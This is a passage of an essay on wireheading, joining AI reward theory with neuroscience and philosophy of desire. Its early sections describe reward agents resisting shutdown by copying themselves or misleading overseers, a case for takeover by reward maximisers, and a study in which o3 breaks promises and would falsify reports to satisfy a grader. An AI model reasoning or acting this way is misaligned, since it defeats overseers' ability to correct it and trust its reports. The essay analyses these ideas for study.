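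The goal-seeking agent earns a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a condition on the agent's observations. Suppose the agent needs 10 steps to meet that condition without the box, but the box could meet it by producing three observations. Using the box would then be worth 1/8 instead of 1/1,024, so the agent will use it if there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that it exists.

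The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce monotonous observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It seeks observations that rule out as many possible worlds as they can, and it learns very little from output it programmed itself.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments, not proofs. The name "goal-seeking" is also misleading, because that agent seeks a certain series of observations, whereas a climber wants to reach the top of the mountain and wouldn't settle for a convincing film of the view. The results therefore show that an agent may deceive itself if its goal concerns only what reaches its sensors, not that agents with goals generally tend to. The knowledge-seeking agent shows that even some agents with sensor-based goals won't deceive themselves.

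The reward agent has an advantage over the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which also use the box. It needs to falsify only its reward, so it can keep observing the world, while the other two replace their observations and can no longer see it. Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent to a drug user, but one that can still reason and take in information, so it is not much like Owen Jennison in his armchair.

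### Keeping the reward coming

An agent that already receives the maximum reward at each step can gain only by receiving it for longer. Ring and Orseau consider what happens if the world can rewrite the agent's code. They compare the reward agent with a "survival agent", which aims only to keep its code unchanged. In a simplified case, the only alternative program is a simple one that sets the box to output 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact, so the best possible reward agent and the best possible survival agent behave identically.

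Suppose the agent gets one unit of reward per step and has a 1 percent chance of shutdown after each step. Its expected total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/0.01 = 100

If the agent can cut the risk to 0.1 percent, the expected total rises to 1/0.001 = 1,000. Even if it received no reward while it worked on its defences, and still faced the old risk of shutdown, it would gain as long as the work took no more than 229 steps, since 0.99<sup>229</sup> × 1,000 is just over 100, the expected total at the old risk.

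An agent that gives up reward now to secure more later is choosing means to an end. It might learn about its power supply, make copies of itself or mislead the people who could switch it off. Its reward signal is as steady as that of a constantly stimulated wirehead, but the signal's future depends on what the agent does, so the agent has a target it can plan for.

How much the agent will do to reduce the risk depends on its patience. If each step's reward counts for only 90 percent as much as the one before, reducing the risk raises the total only from about 9.2 to 9.9, so the agent would give up very little to do it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) discuss this kind of shortsightedness as a safeguard in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, though they have concerns about all the safeguards they consider.

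Cohen and colleagues also explain how an agent could come to pursue the signal when its designers intended something else. Suppose that the counter has always gone up when the agent made paperclips. The agent can't tell from this whether it is supposed to increase the number of paperclips or the counter reading. Action A earns 10 on either hypothesis. Action B earns 1,000 if the goal is to increase the reading, but nothing if the goal is to make paperclips. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore pick B if it gives the reading hypothesis more than a 1 percent chance. Once it has tried B, nothing it observes can refute that hypothesis.

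*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes how an agent could give itself maximal reward for the rest of its life by taking over the world and neutralising every intelligent threat. This would be correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument is strong if the agent is patient, very capable and actually maximises reward. A weaker agent might do better by hiding or negotiating, which Ring and Orseau mention as ways for their goal-seeking agent to find a safe place to use the box.

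### Caring about the dogs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) replied to Ring and Orseau with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, probably resting, and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness as his model of the world represents it, and he would avoid any delusion that stopped him knowing how they were. Watching a film deceives his senses but doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

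Hibbard proposes building agents in the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. In his main example, the environment has three on-off variables that run through a cycle of seven states, with a 1 percent chance at each step that one of them goes the wrong way. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly names the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the third variable. After 50 steps without observing the variables, the chance that the cycle has run undisturbed is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent.

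This reason for observing depends on the 1 percent. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable world, the agent would no longer need to observe anything once it had learned the pattern. It would have no reason to prefer false observations either.

Yudkowsky made a related point using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. A designer who wanted an AI in this world to maximise the number of gliders would struggle to find any quantity in the cells touching the AI's sensors that matched the number of gliders elsewhere. The AI should instead use its sensor readings to update a model of the grid, and count the gliders in that model.

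However, the designer has to state the goal before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having it look for something in its model that matches. It might find no match or the wrong one. An agent that matched "John Smith" to a photograph of him would direct its efforts at the photograph instead of the man. It would still be pursuing its goal, as much as Hibbard is when he tries to make his dogs happy.

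Daniel Dewey, who raised similar worries about reward-maximising agents in 2011, also favoured agents that apply a utility function to predicted futures. One critic objected that any real machine of this kind must contain one part that calculates expected utility and another that picks the action with the highest result, so the machine is only maximising the first part's output. Dewey answered that the agent uses its present utility function to choose between futures, and does not try to bring about futures in which it will assign high numbers. Similarly, a traveller using a map to find the station wouldn't get there by writing "station" across their own street on the map.

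Dewey's answer seems right, and it applies equally to animals, which also use signals inside their own heads to pursue things outside them.

Dewey also proposed agents that learn their utility function from evidence, for designers who can't write it down. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might tamper with the evidence to make it support a function that is easier to satisfy. They propose allowing only actions that leave the agent's expected belief about the true utility function unchanged. By analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't in itself change your belief about whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should. The rule forbids holding up a picture of milk before looking.

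In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applied his account to drugs. He wrote that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his world model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, and he judges this by his current values. This is a good reason, but others who have the same reason take the drug anyway. A person's desires can conflict, whereas an agent with one utility function has nothing to overrule it.

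### Whose goal has failed?

The agent that picks B fails to make paperclips, but it is less clear that it fails at anything it was trying to do. In 2012, Anja Heinisch proposed a definition of wireheading meant to cover both people and machines. It distinguishes an agent's true utility, which depends on how things really are, from its substitute utility, which depends on its model of them. The agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately looks for such gaps or creates them. If paperclips are what truly matter, action B has a true utility of 0 and a substitute utility of 1,000.

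Yudkowsky replied that a machine like this does exactly what its programmers defined it to do. It has no inner conflict and no second set of values to betray, and it falls short only of what its programmers intended.

Yudkowsky is right about an agent built to maximise the counter, and in that case "true utility" refers to what somebody else wanted. Heinisch's distinction fits better when the agent is failing to meet its own standard. Suppose an agent's scoring rule counts paperclips, but a fault in its model makes it record photographs of paperclips as real ones. If it discovered the fault and went back to making paperclips, it would have been making a mistake by its own standard. The counter-maximiser would still choose B even if it knew everything about the counter. What an agent does when it finds out about the gap is therefore better evidence of its goal than the gap itself.

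Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argued that there is no natural category of wireheading. In his example, an AI is rewarded when a human tester presses a button to approve of its behaviour, and it tricks the tester into pressing the button. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, then the same software doing the same thing is carrying out the developers' wishes.

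Later that year, Armstrong proposed a narrower definition in *Defining AI wireheading*. Under this definition, an agent wireheads if it neglects some goal and takes control of a narrow channel that was supposed to measure progress toward that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. Armstrong considered Heinisch's definition too general because it covered almost any case in which an agent pursues a proxy at the expense of the real objective.

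The main example is an AI that controls the weather and whose task is to raise air pressure. If it rewrites its own reward counter, or builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is a disaster but not wireheading, because the AI has changed the atmosphere itself and not just the measurement. Armstrong accepts that there are cases in between. The domes could grow and merge until a single dome covered the planet, with no exact point where the wireheading stopped.

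Armstrong's inspector story convincingly shows that whether the word "wireheading" applies to an AI depends on what its developers want. But in both versions of the story, the AI is trying to get someone to press the button, and it would go about it in the same way. So calling an agent "only a wirehead" is no reason to deny that it has a goal. The rat at the lever has no developer, so anyone who says it is cheating has to say whose purpose it is cheating. The most interesting answer would be a purpose of the rat's own.

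### Do trained agents want reward?

So far the designer has written "maximise reward" into the agent, but in practice developers often use reward to train an agent. A program scores what the agent does and adjusts the agent's inner workings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, credit Alex Turner (2022) with the observation that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or having any concept of reward. They also cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

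In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes explains how this could happen even in an agent that plans ahead. He imagines an agent that starts with no desires, and a demon that edits its desires. The demon sees the reward signal and tries to make the strength of each desire match the reward that follows. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something that turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as crediting the reward to whatever the agent is thinking about. Together, the agent and demon form a system that maximises reward, but the agent only wants what the demon has made it want.

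For example, suppose that sweets always bring a child a reward of 10, and that the demon closes half the remaining gap between desire and reward each time. The child's desire for sweets rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and soon it is almost 10. Later the child learns that sweets work by setting off certain signals in the brain. By then the demon has almost nothing left to correct, so it gives the signals little credit. The child knows about the signals but barely wants them. If the child had thought about sweets and signals together from the start, and the demon had split the credit equally, the child's desire for each would have ended up at about 5.

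Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Millard and colleagues' experiment with lights and added sounds relied on it.

Byrnes concludes that an agent might well have a weak drive to wirehead, meaning it would like more reward if other things were equal. He thinks a strong drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, is much less likely, because its learning process will have given other things some of the credit for past rewards. If somebody controlled a robot with a reward button, the robot might or might not want to grab the button.

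This account also suggests why an electrode has such a strong effect. The first burst of current is unpredicted, so the demon has a large gap to close, and whatever the animal is doing or noticing gets the credit. That would fit Olds's first rat, which kept returning to its corner. An animal whose electrode had never been switched on would have no desire for current, just as people don't become addicted to cocaine by reading about it.

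Højmark and colleagues set out to measure reward-seeking in existing models, whereas Byrnes's argument is about what could happen. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

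Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and company leaders who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking. The grader's preference had to conflict with someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that its users shared it.

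They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken at successive stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Their preferences among users, company leaders and European law changed much less.

A further test put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

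| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The method has some support. Højmark and colleagues first tested it on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one, though it did less well with a model trained to please users. The o3 results cover only a narrow range of tasks, mostly in coding, and the increase was weaker on some tests than others. But they show that it is no longer safe to assume that reward only shapes a particular model, since enough training of this kind seems to have made o3 respond to the reward process itself. This doesn't refute Turner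 or Byrnes, who argued only that trained agents need not seek reward.

The experiment resembles the psychologists' tests for goal-directed action, but unlike Rossi and colleagues' mice, the late o3 snapshot had no chance to relearn a response by trial and error. It had read about what graders reward and applied this knowledge to its choices without having been rewarded for acting on it. This is good evidence that knowledge of a result guided its behaviour, but weaker evidence of desire, because nobody tested whether the model would stop if the grader's approval lost its value.

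It is also quite different from wireheading, because a model that breaks a promise to finish a task is doing what it thinks the grader wants and hasn't tampered with the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers two different motives. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that its developers won't change it and it can pursue something else later. Models with these two motives could behave identically throughout training. If each got a delusion box that guaranteed approval forever, the first would only have to protect the box, while the second could start pursuing its other goal.

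## Wanting, enjoying and caring: what matters to a wirehead

An artificial agent with a single utility function can't want one thing and value another, but people often do. A smoker may want a cigarette badly, hardly enjoy it, and care much more about living to see a grandchild grow up. So a rat that works for brain stimulation may not enjoy it, and a person who does enjoy it may care more about something else.

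### Wanting without liking

Animals will go to great lengths for stimulation. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe rats that run uphill and leap over hurdles to reach a lever, or put up with shocks from an electrified grid. They also report an unpublished account of macaques that refused to let go of the switch when the session ended. The experimenter wasn't strong enough to pull the switch away, so a mechanic on the air-force base eventually rigged up a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to do it. Such effort makes it natural to assume that the stimulation feels wonderful.

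*Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008), a review by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, separates two parts of reward. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to something, such as a sweet taste. "Wanting" is the pull that makes a thing, or a cue for it, attractive and worth approaching. Both can occur without awareness, which is why the review puts the words in quotation marks. Conscious desire, in which someone has a particular thing in mind and may imagine getting it, also depends on the cortex. A creature could therefore be drawn to something without having what most people would call a goal.

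Rats can't report how much they enjoy something, so researchers judge it from their facial reactions. According to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, rodents, human infants and other primates share many facial reactions to tastes. They typically lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips normally. After training that gave them an aversion to the taste, they gaped at it instead, so the reaction wasn't just a fixed reflex. The leading theory in the 1980s, which Berridge also believed, was that dopamine caused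 pleasure, so rats without it should stop enjoying sugar.

The opposite can also happen. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them lick their lips more. According to *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure*, some of the electrodes that rats press levers to switch on have the same effect.

People show a similar split. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They wanted something in Berridge's sense, but they didn't believe the button would give them anything,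 so their pressing would fail the psychologists' test for goal-directed action.

The facial evidence concerns only the pleasure of tastes, and an electrode might produce an enjoyable feeling of its own without making sugar any nicer. So neither hard work for stimulation nor a lack of extra lip-licking proves whether the stimulation is pleasant. Anatomy gives some reason to doubt that it is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's circuits for liking as small and fragile and its circuits for wanting as more robust. An electrode near both therefore seems more likely to produce craving than pleasure.

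### A rod that hurts and a lever that mice let go

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out something painful. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod sticking out of one wall. The rod gave a mild electric shock when touched, but it took up only about 2 percent of the floor and was easy to avoid. Whenever the rat came within about 2 cm of the rod, a laser excited light-sensitive neurons in its central amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance. In one group of rats, the light could excite every type of neuron there, and in another, only neurons with one kind of dopamine receptor.

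Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, touched the rod about three times on the first day, kicked bedding at it and then kept away. Over three days they averaged 1.75 shocks a session. Both stimulated groups averaged about 14, even though the experimenters removed any rat that reached 20. When a box blocked and hid the rod, stimulated rats climbed over the box and took a shock 10 to 12 times a session, compared with 1.4 times for the controls.

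The shocks apparently still hurt, because the rats often flinched. On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and they took only two or three shocks each. On the fifth day the laser came back, and they took about 11.

Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shocks added to the rod's attraction, and three findings suggest that the rats weren't just putting up with the shocks to get the laser. Of the 35 stimulated rats that had the chance to work for the laser alone, 11 didn't do so, though they had touched the rod nearly as often as the others. Any rat could also have got the laser without a shock by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none did. When the experimenters replaced the rod with a harmless one that still triggered the laser, stimulated rats touched it no more than controls did.

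The last of these tests is weaker than it looks. The stimulated rats touched the harmless rod 18 to 20 times a session, more often than they touched the one that shocked them. The harmless rod seems unattractive only because the four control rats touched it more, about 25 times. Nobody gave the rats a choice between the two rods, which would have been a better test.

Nguyen and Berridge think it is more accurate to say that the rats wanted the rod than that they wanted shocks. If so, stimulating an animal's brain can make it want something that is neither the stimulation nor anything it enjoys. The thing it wants depends on what it is near when the stimulation comes.

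Rossi and colleagues looked for enjoyment in a different way, by letting four of their self-stimulating mice keep the laser on for as long as they held the lever down. If the stimulation felt good from the start, the mice should have learned to hold on. Instead, over six daily sessions, their presses became shorter while the number of presses stayed about the same, so they got less stimulation in total. If the mice were regulating anything, it was the number of stimulations rather than the total amount.

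Rossi and colleagues conclude that the stimulation wasn't an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong. They leave open the possibility that the pleasure came later, or that it came from the sharp drop in the dopamine signal when the laser stopped, in which case the mice would have enjoyed letting go of the lever. The mice may also never have learned that holding the lever longer made the stimulation last longer, which is hard to rule out with four mice and six sessions.

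### What people with electrodes did and said

People can describe what stimulation is like, but the most famous reports come from unethical experiments. Beginning in 1950, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into the brains of patients in New Orleans. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. In an experiment published in 1963, Heath's group gave a lever and a button to a man with electrodes in eight brain structures, and kept changing which electrode each one controlled. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

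The best-known patient is a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. He was unhappy and had a drug problem, and the military had thrown him out for "homosexual tendencies", which Heath was trying to cure. The BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 used a button to stimulate himself some 1,500 times in three hours. He averaged about one press every seven seconds, a little slower than Olds and Milner's first rat, and protested vigorously when the session ended.

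Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure* questions whether B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath never quoted him as saying it felt nice, and the stimulation made him want more sex and more button-pressing without producing an orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that Heath reported sexual arousal in 54 patients when the same general region was stimulated, but never an orgasm.

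These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't establish that B-19 felt only craving. Many pleasures don't end in orgasm, and the lack of a quotation is weak evidence about what someone felt. Heath's summary isn't strong evidence either, because Heath wanted the treatment to work and B-19, as a patient, had reason to tell him what he hoped to hear. Even Heath's 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which reports on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

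A later case has fewer of these problems, because the patient used her stimulator at home and nobody was trying to get her to use it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, according to the report as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She also tampered with the device to increase the current.

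In the clinic, she described an undercurrent of anxiety mixed with the erotic sensations, and also extreme thirst and alternating hot and cold feelings. At times she begged to have her access to the stimulator limited, then demanded it back after a short break.

Her case shows that someone can persistently pursue stimulation, even altering the equipment to get more, and still want to be stopped. But she was one patient, in poor health, with an electrode in a part of the brain that mainly relays touch and pain, so her case can't establish what a wire in the reward system would usually do to a person.

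### Enjoying something and wanting nothing

Suppose the current does feel good. Whether someone who enjoys it must also want something depends on what pleasure is.

According to the philosopher Chris Heathwood, a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants, for its own sake, to be having it at that moment. Two people eating the same curry might feel the same burning in their mouths, but it is a pleasure only for the one who wants to feel it. On this theory, if Owen Jennison is enjoying the current in his armchair, he has at least one desire. It is odd to call that desire a goal, since he already has what he wants and doesn't need to do anything to get it. Wanting the current to continue tomorrow would be a further desire, because the first is about the present.

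Others think pleasure is simply a way experiences can feel, as redness is a way things can look. If so, Jennison could feel great pleasure and want nothing, not even for the pleasure to continue. *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure* mentions the suggestion that true bliss might be liking without wanting.

Brain research hasn't settled the question. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* considers whether experiences become pleasant when the brain adds activity from a common pleasure circuit, or whether different pleasures have different bases. It reports that the evidence so far suggests quite similar brain activity in very different pleasures. That fits with a common feeling, but the shared activity might equally be how the brain wants the experience it is having.

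The rats without dopamine look like a counterexample to Heathwood, since they licked their lips at sugar but pursued nothing. Heathwood could reply that the rats no longer wanted things they didn't have, but still wanted the taste while it was in their mouths. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a rat that wanted the taste might behave exactly like one that merely enjoyed it.

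In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward. This means that perceiving or thinking of it tends to set off the signal that drives reward learning. For example, a father wants his daughter to be happy if the thought that she is happy tends to set off this signal. Desires usually lead to action and pleasure too, but neither is what makes them desires.

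On this theory, the current alone doesn't amount to a desire for anything, because an electrode sets off the signal without any thought or perception of a reward. A rat acquires a desire for stimulation only if its brain comes to treat stimulation as a reward. Jennison's old desires might survive under the current as long as thoughts of his friends could still affect the signal. If the current kept the signal at its maximum, so that nothing could change it, it would be hard to say whether those desires were still there. We could say that they were still there but blocked, or that they were gone because the connection that made them desires no longer did anything.

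In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who think, feel and care about the weather. They hope for sun and are disappointed by rain, but they can't do anything about it and aren't disposed to try. If such creatures are possible, desire doesn't require action or even a disposition to act.

People who are aware after a brain injury but unable to communicate are in a partly similar position, and *Can they Feel?* asks whether they can experience pleasure. Few people would conclude that such a patient wants nothing just because the patient does nothing. But these patients could once act, and their brains still contain much of what guided their actions. The only thing connecting a Weather Watcher's hope to sun rather than rain is how the Watcher feels when the weather changes. Anyone who thinks that isn't enough will deny that the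 Weather Watchers want anything.

If Strawson is right, Jennison's stillness doesn't show that he has no desires. He might be hoping that a friend will visit. But a hope that can never lead to action isn't a goal in the sense of something he is pursuing.

### What a wirehead cares about

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished caring about something from desiring it. He observed that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable to its loss and are also disposed to keep desiring it. Someone who stops wanting an ice cream has lost nothing, but someone who cares about music will be troubled to notice that it no longer moves them, and may try to revive their interest. So we can find out what a wirehead cares about by asking how it would respond to losing a desire, as well as to losing the thing it desires.

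The rat at the lever probably fails this test. The macaques fought to keep the switch, but nothing suggests that they would have fought to keep wanting it, or that they could have understood a threat to that desire. So a self-stimulating animal can have stimulation as a goal without caring about it in Frankfurt's sense. It can also have had earlier goals, such as food, without caring about them, and it can have goals without caring whether it has any. Frankfurt's standard may be too strict, since a dog that waits for its owner every evening seems to care about the owner without having a view about its own desires. If caring is just a lasting attachment that guides behaviour, a rat that returned to the lever every day might care about the current.

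A self-stimulating person could meet the full standard. Suppose two people addicted to electrical current have each sold their furniture to pay for the droud, and someone offers them a free, painless cure for the desire. One refuses, because a life without the current seems empty. The other accepts at once. Both have stimulation as a goal, but only the first cares about it. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt called such addicts "willing" and "unwilling", and contrasted them with the "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them guides their actions.

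The unwilling addict probably still cares about other things, since that is usually why people want to be cured. Louis Wu's use of a timer shows the same kind of concern for a life outside the current. An addict could also take the cure with no particular goal to return to, hoping to find one. That addict would care about having goals, much like the depressed patient who agrees to brain surgery. Frankfurt thought people have good reason to care about having something to care about, because life would otherwise be aimless and dull.

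It is harder to say what a constantly stimulated person cares about, because he doesn't have to do anything to get the current. But a sleeping parent still cares about their children. In the same way, Jennison might care about the current while doing nothing to get it, if he would make plans to protect it when necessary. He might also still care about his friends. If he could and would get up on hearing one of them call for help, then he never stopped caring, even if nobody called. And he might care about having goals if it would trouble him to learn that he no longer had any. All of this depends on what the current leaves intact. If it made him unable to be troubled by anything, he would have no concerns, at least until someone switched it off.

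The agent that has edited itself to assign 100 to every outcome doesn't have stimulation as a goal, doesn't care about what it wanted before, and doesn't mind having no goals. It wouldn't resist if someone restored its old goals.

### When the wire conflicts with everything else

Portenoy's patient spent far more time stimulating herself than trying to stop, but she also asked for the stimulator to be taken away. An economist inferring what she really wanted from her choices would have to count that request as a choice, not dismiss it as talk. It was a clever choice, because it would work even when the craving returned. Time spent on an activity partly measures how strong the pull is, and Robinson and Berridge argue that in addiction the pull can grow while the pleasure stays the same or declines. They describe people with intense urges to take a drug despite a sincere wish to quit.

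On Frankfurt's account, whether her real self was the one that asked for help depends on which desire she stood behind when she considered them both. We can't tell from the published details, and she may not have had a settled view. She may have asked for help because she was anxious or because her family was upset, and she may have been just as sincere when she demanded the stimulator back. We might favor the request for help only because it sounds more respectable.

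Either way, she had at least two goals, and one of them was about the other. A wirehead who regrets the wire has a richer set of goals than one who doesn't. If an agent with a single utility function accepted a wire that changed the function, it couldn't regret the wire, because it would no longer have the original function to judge it by.

Regret also depends on whether the current suppresses a person's earlier goals or erases them. Suppose two people leave their families for the wire, and after ten years the power fails. One remembers her children within the hour and is appalled at what she has missed. The other remembers them just as clearly but no longer cares about them. The first woman's concern for her children was suppressed and the second's was erased, though the two may have behaved identically while the current was on. The second woman feels no regret, but her children have lost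 as much as the first woman's.

### Refusing the machine and refusing to leave it

Nozick used the experience machine to argue that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine provides only the experience of both. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on LessWrong, replaces it with a machine that gives maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life. To remove worries about interference, its builders launch it and its user into deep space at nearly the speed of light. The user would be a wirehead with a secure supply of constant stimulation. According to the essay, most people would refuse to use this machine.

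The essay adds Berridge's evidence that wanting and liking are separate, and concludes that we desire more than pleasure. That may well be true, but the evidence doesn't quite establish it, because a hedonist can agree that people crave things that won't please them and call this a common and unfortunate mistake. One of the essay's readers objected that people's predictions about themselves are nearly worthless, and pointed to the hold the online game World of Warcraft has on its players. Another argued that a proper machine would stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. Such a machine would make its users want to stay, so their desire to stay would not be evidence that they had chosen well.

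Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation for the refusals, that people prefer whatever life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed Nozick's case by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and could now leave or stay. When the story gave no details of their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. When they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent did. When they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half still chose to stay.

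About half of these students stayed even when the real life waiting for them was that of a rich artist in Monaco. If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality above everything else, nearly all of the students should have left, so attachment to a familiar life probably explains some of the refusals. But the result doesn't help the hedonist much, because someone who wanted only pleasure would compare how enjoyable the two lives were likely to be, and the artist's life sounds fairly enjoyable.

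Attachment to a familiar life isn't necessarily a bias, either. People care about particular friends, places and projects, and a student who stays in the machine may be staying for people they have loved for years, even though those people don't exist. The pleasure machine offers no friends or projects, not even simulated ones. To reverse that thought experiment, we would have to ask someone who has felt only bliss for years whether they would like to stop. They might say no because bliss is good, because it is familiar, or because the current makes them want more of it.

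### How well is a wirehead's life going?

According to hedonism, a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The two theories usually give similar answers, because people tend to enjoy getting what they want, but they can disagree about how well a wirehead's life goes.

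Suppose a wire produces a strong craving for more stimulation but little or no pleasure, as Berridge suspects many electrodes do. A wirehead with a working button gets what it craves thousands of times a day. A simple desire theory implies that its life is going very well, while hedonism implies that it is going poorly. Derek Parfit made the same point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure, but you will always have plenty of it. A simple desire theory implies that the person who injected you has done you a favour, which is hard to believe.

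Desire theorists have ways to avoid this result. Parfit considered counting only people's desires about their lives as a whole, and most people would rather not have a life of satisfied addiction. Portenoy's patient seems to have had such a desire when she asked for help. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person, not mere dispositions to choose them. That would exclude the cocaine users' preference for a button they thought was worthless. Whether it would exclude B-19's desire to press his button depends on how the button seemed to him, which we don't know.

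Erasing desires causes a different problem, because whether the person ends up better off depends on how we measure desire satisfaction. Suppose someone has ten equally strong desires, of which six are satisfied and four are not. A wire then replaces all ten with a single desire for electric current, which is as strong as each of the old ones and always satisfied. If we subtract the frustrated desires from the satisfied ones, the result falls from 2 to 1, so the person is worse off. But if we measure the share of desires that are satisfied, it rises from 60 to 100 percent, so the person is better off. If the new desire is five times as strong as each of the old ones, the person is better off by both measures.

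Many people will feel that neither sum explains what is wrong with the exchange. Richard Arneson (2006) imagined a pill that would make a happily married philosopher lose all his present desires and acquire others that are easier to satisfy. If he doesn't want to take it, it seems strange to tell him he is mistaken because his future self will be so pleased. One reply is to give priority to the desires he already has, and no credit for creating new ones just to satisfy them. This protects him before he takes the pill, but afterwards he has only the new desires, so the same rule would count against restoring the old ones.

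The self-edited agent, which assigns 100 to every outcome, has the same preferences as an agent that assigns 0 or minus 100 to every outcome, because adding the same amount to every outcome's number leaves the order of preference unchanged. The 100 therefore doesn't indicate a life of perfect satisfaction. The agent has no satisfied desires and no frustrated ones, so the difference between them is zero and the share of its desires that are satisfied is zero divided by zero. On a desire theory, nothing that happens to it now is good or bad for it. On hedonism, that depends on whether it feels anything, which we can't learn from its utility function.

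The theories disagree most sharply about a being that wants nothing and seems to be full of pleasure. If pleasure is a felt quality, a hedonist can say that the being's life is excellent and that cutting the current would be a terrible loss for it. If Heathwood is right about pleasure, a being that wants nothing can't be enjoying anything, because anything that enjoys a sensation wants to be having it. Someone deciding whether to cut Jennison's current would therefore need to know more than whether he was smiling. If he no longer wanted anything, the only wishes of his they could consult would be those he had before the current began.
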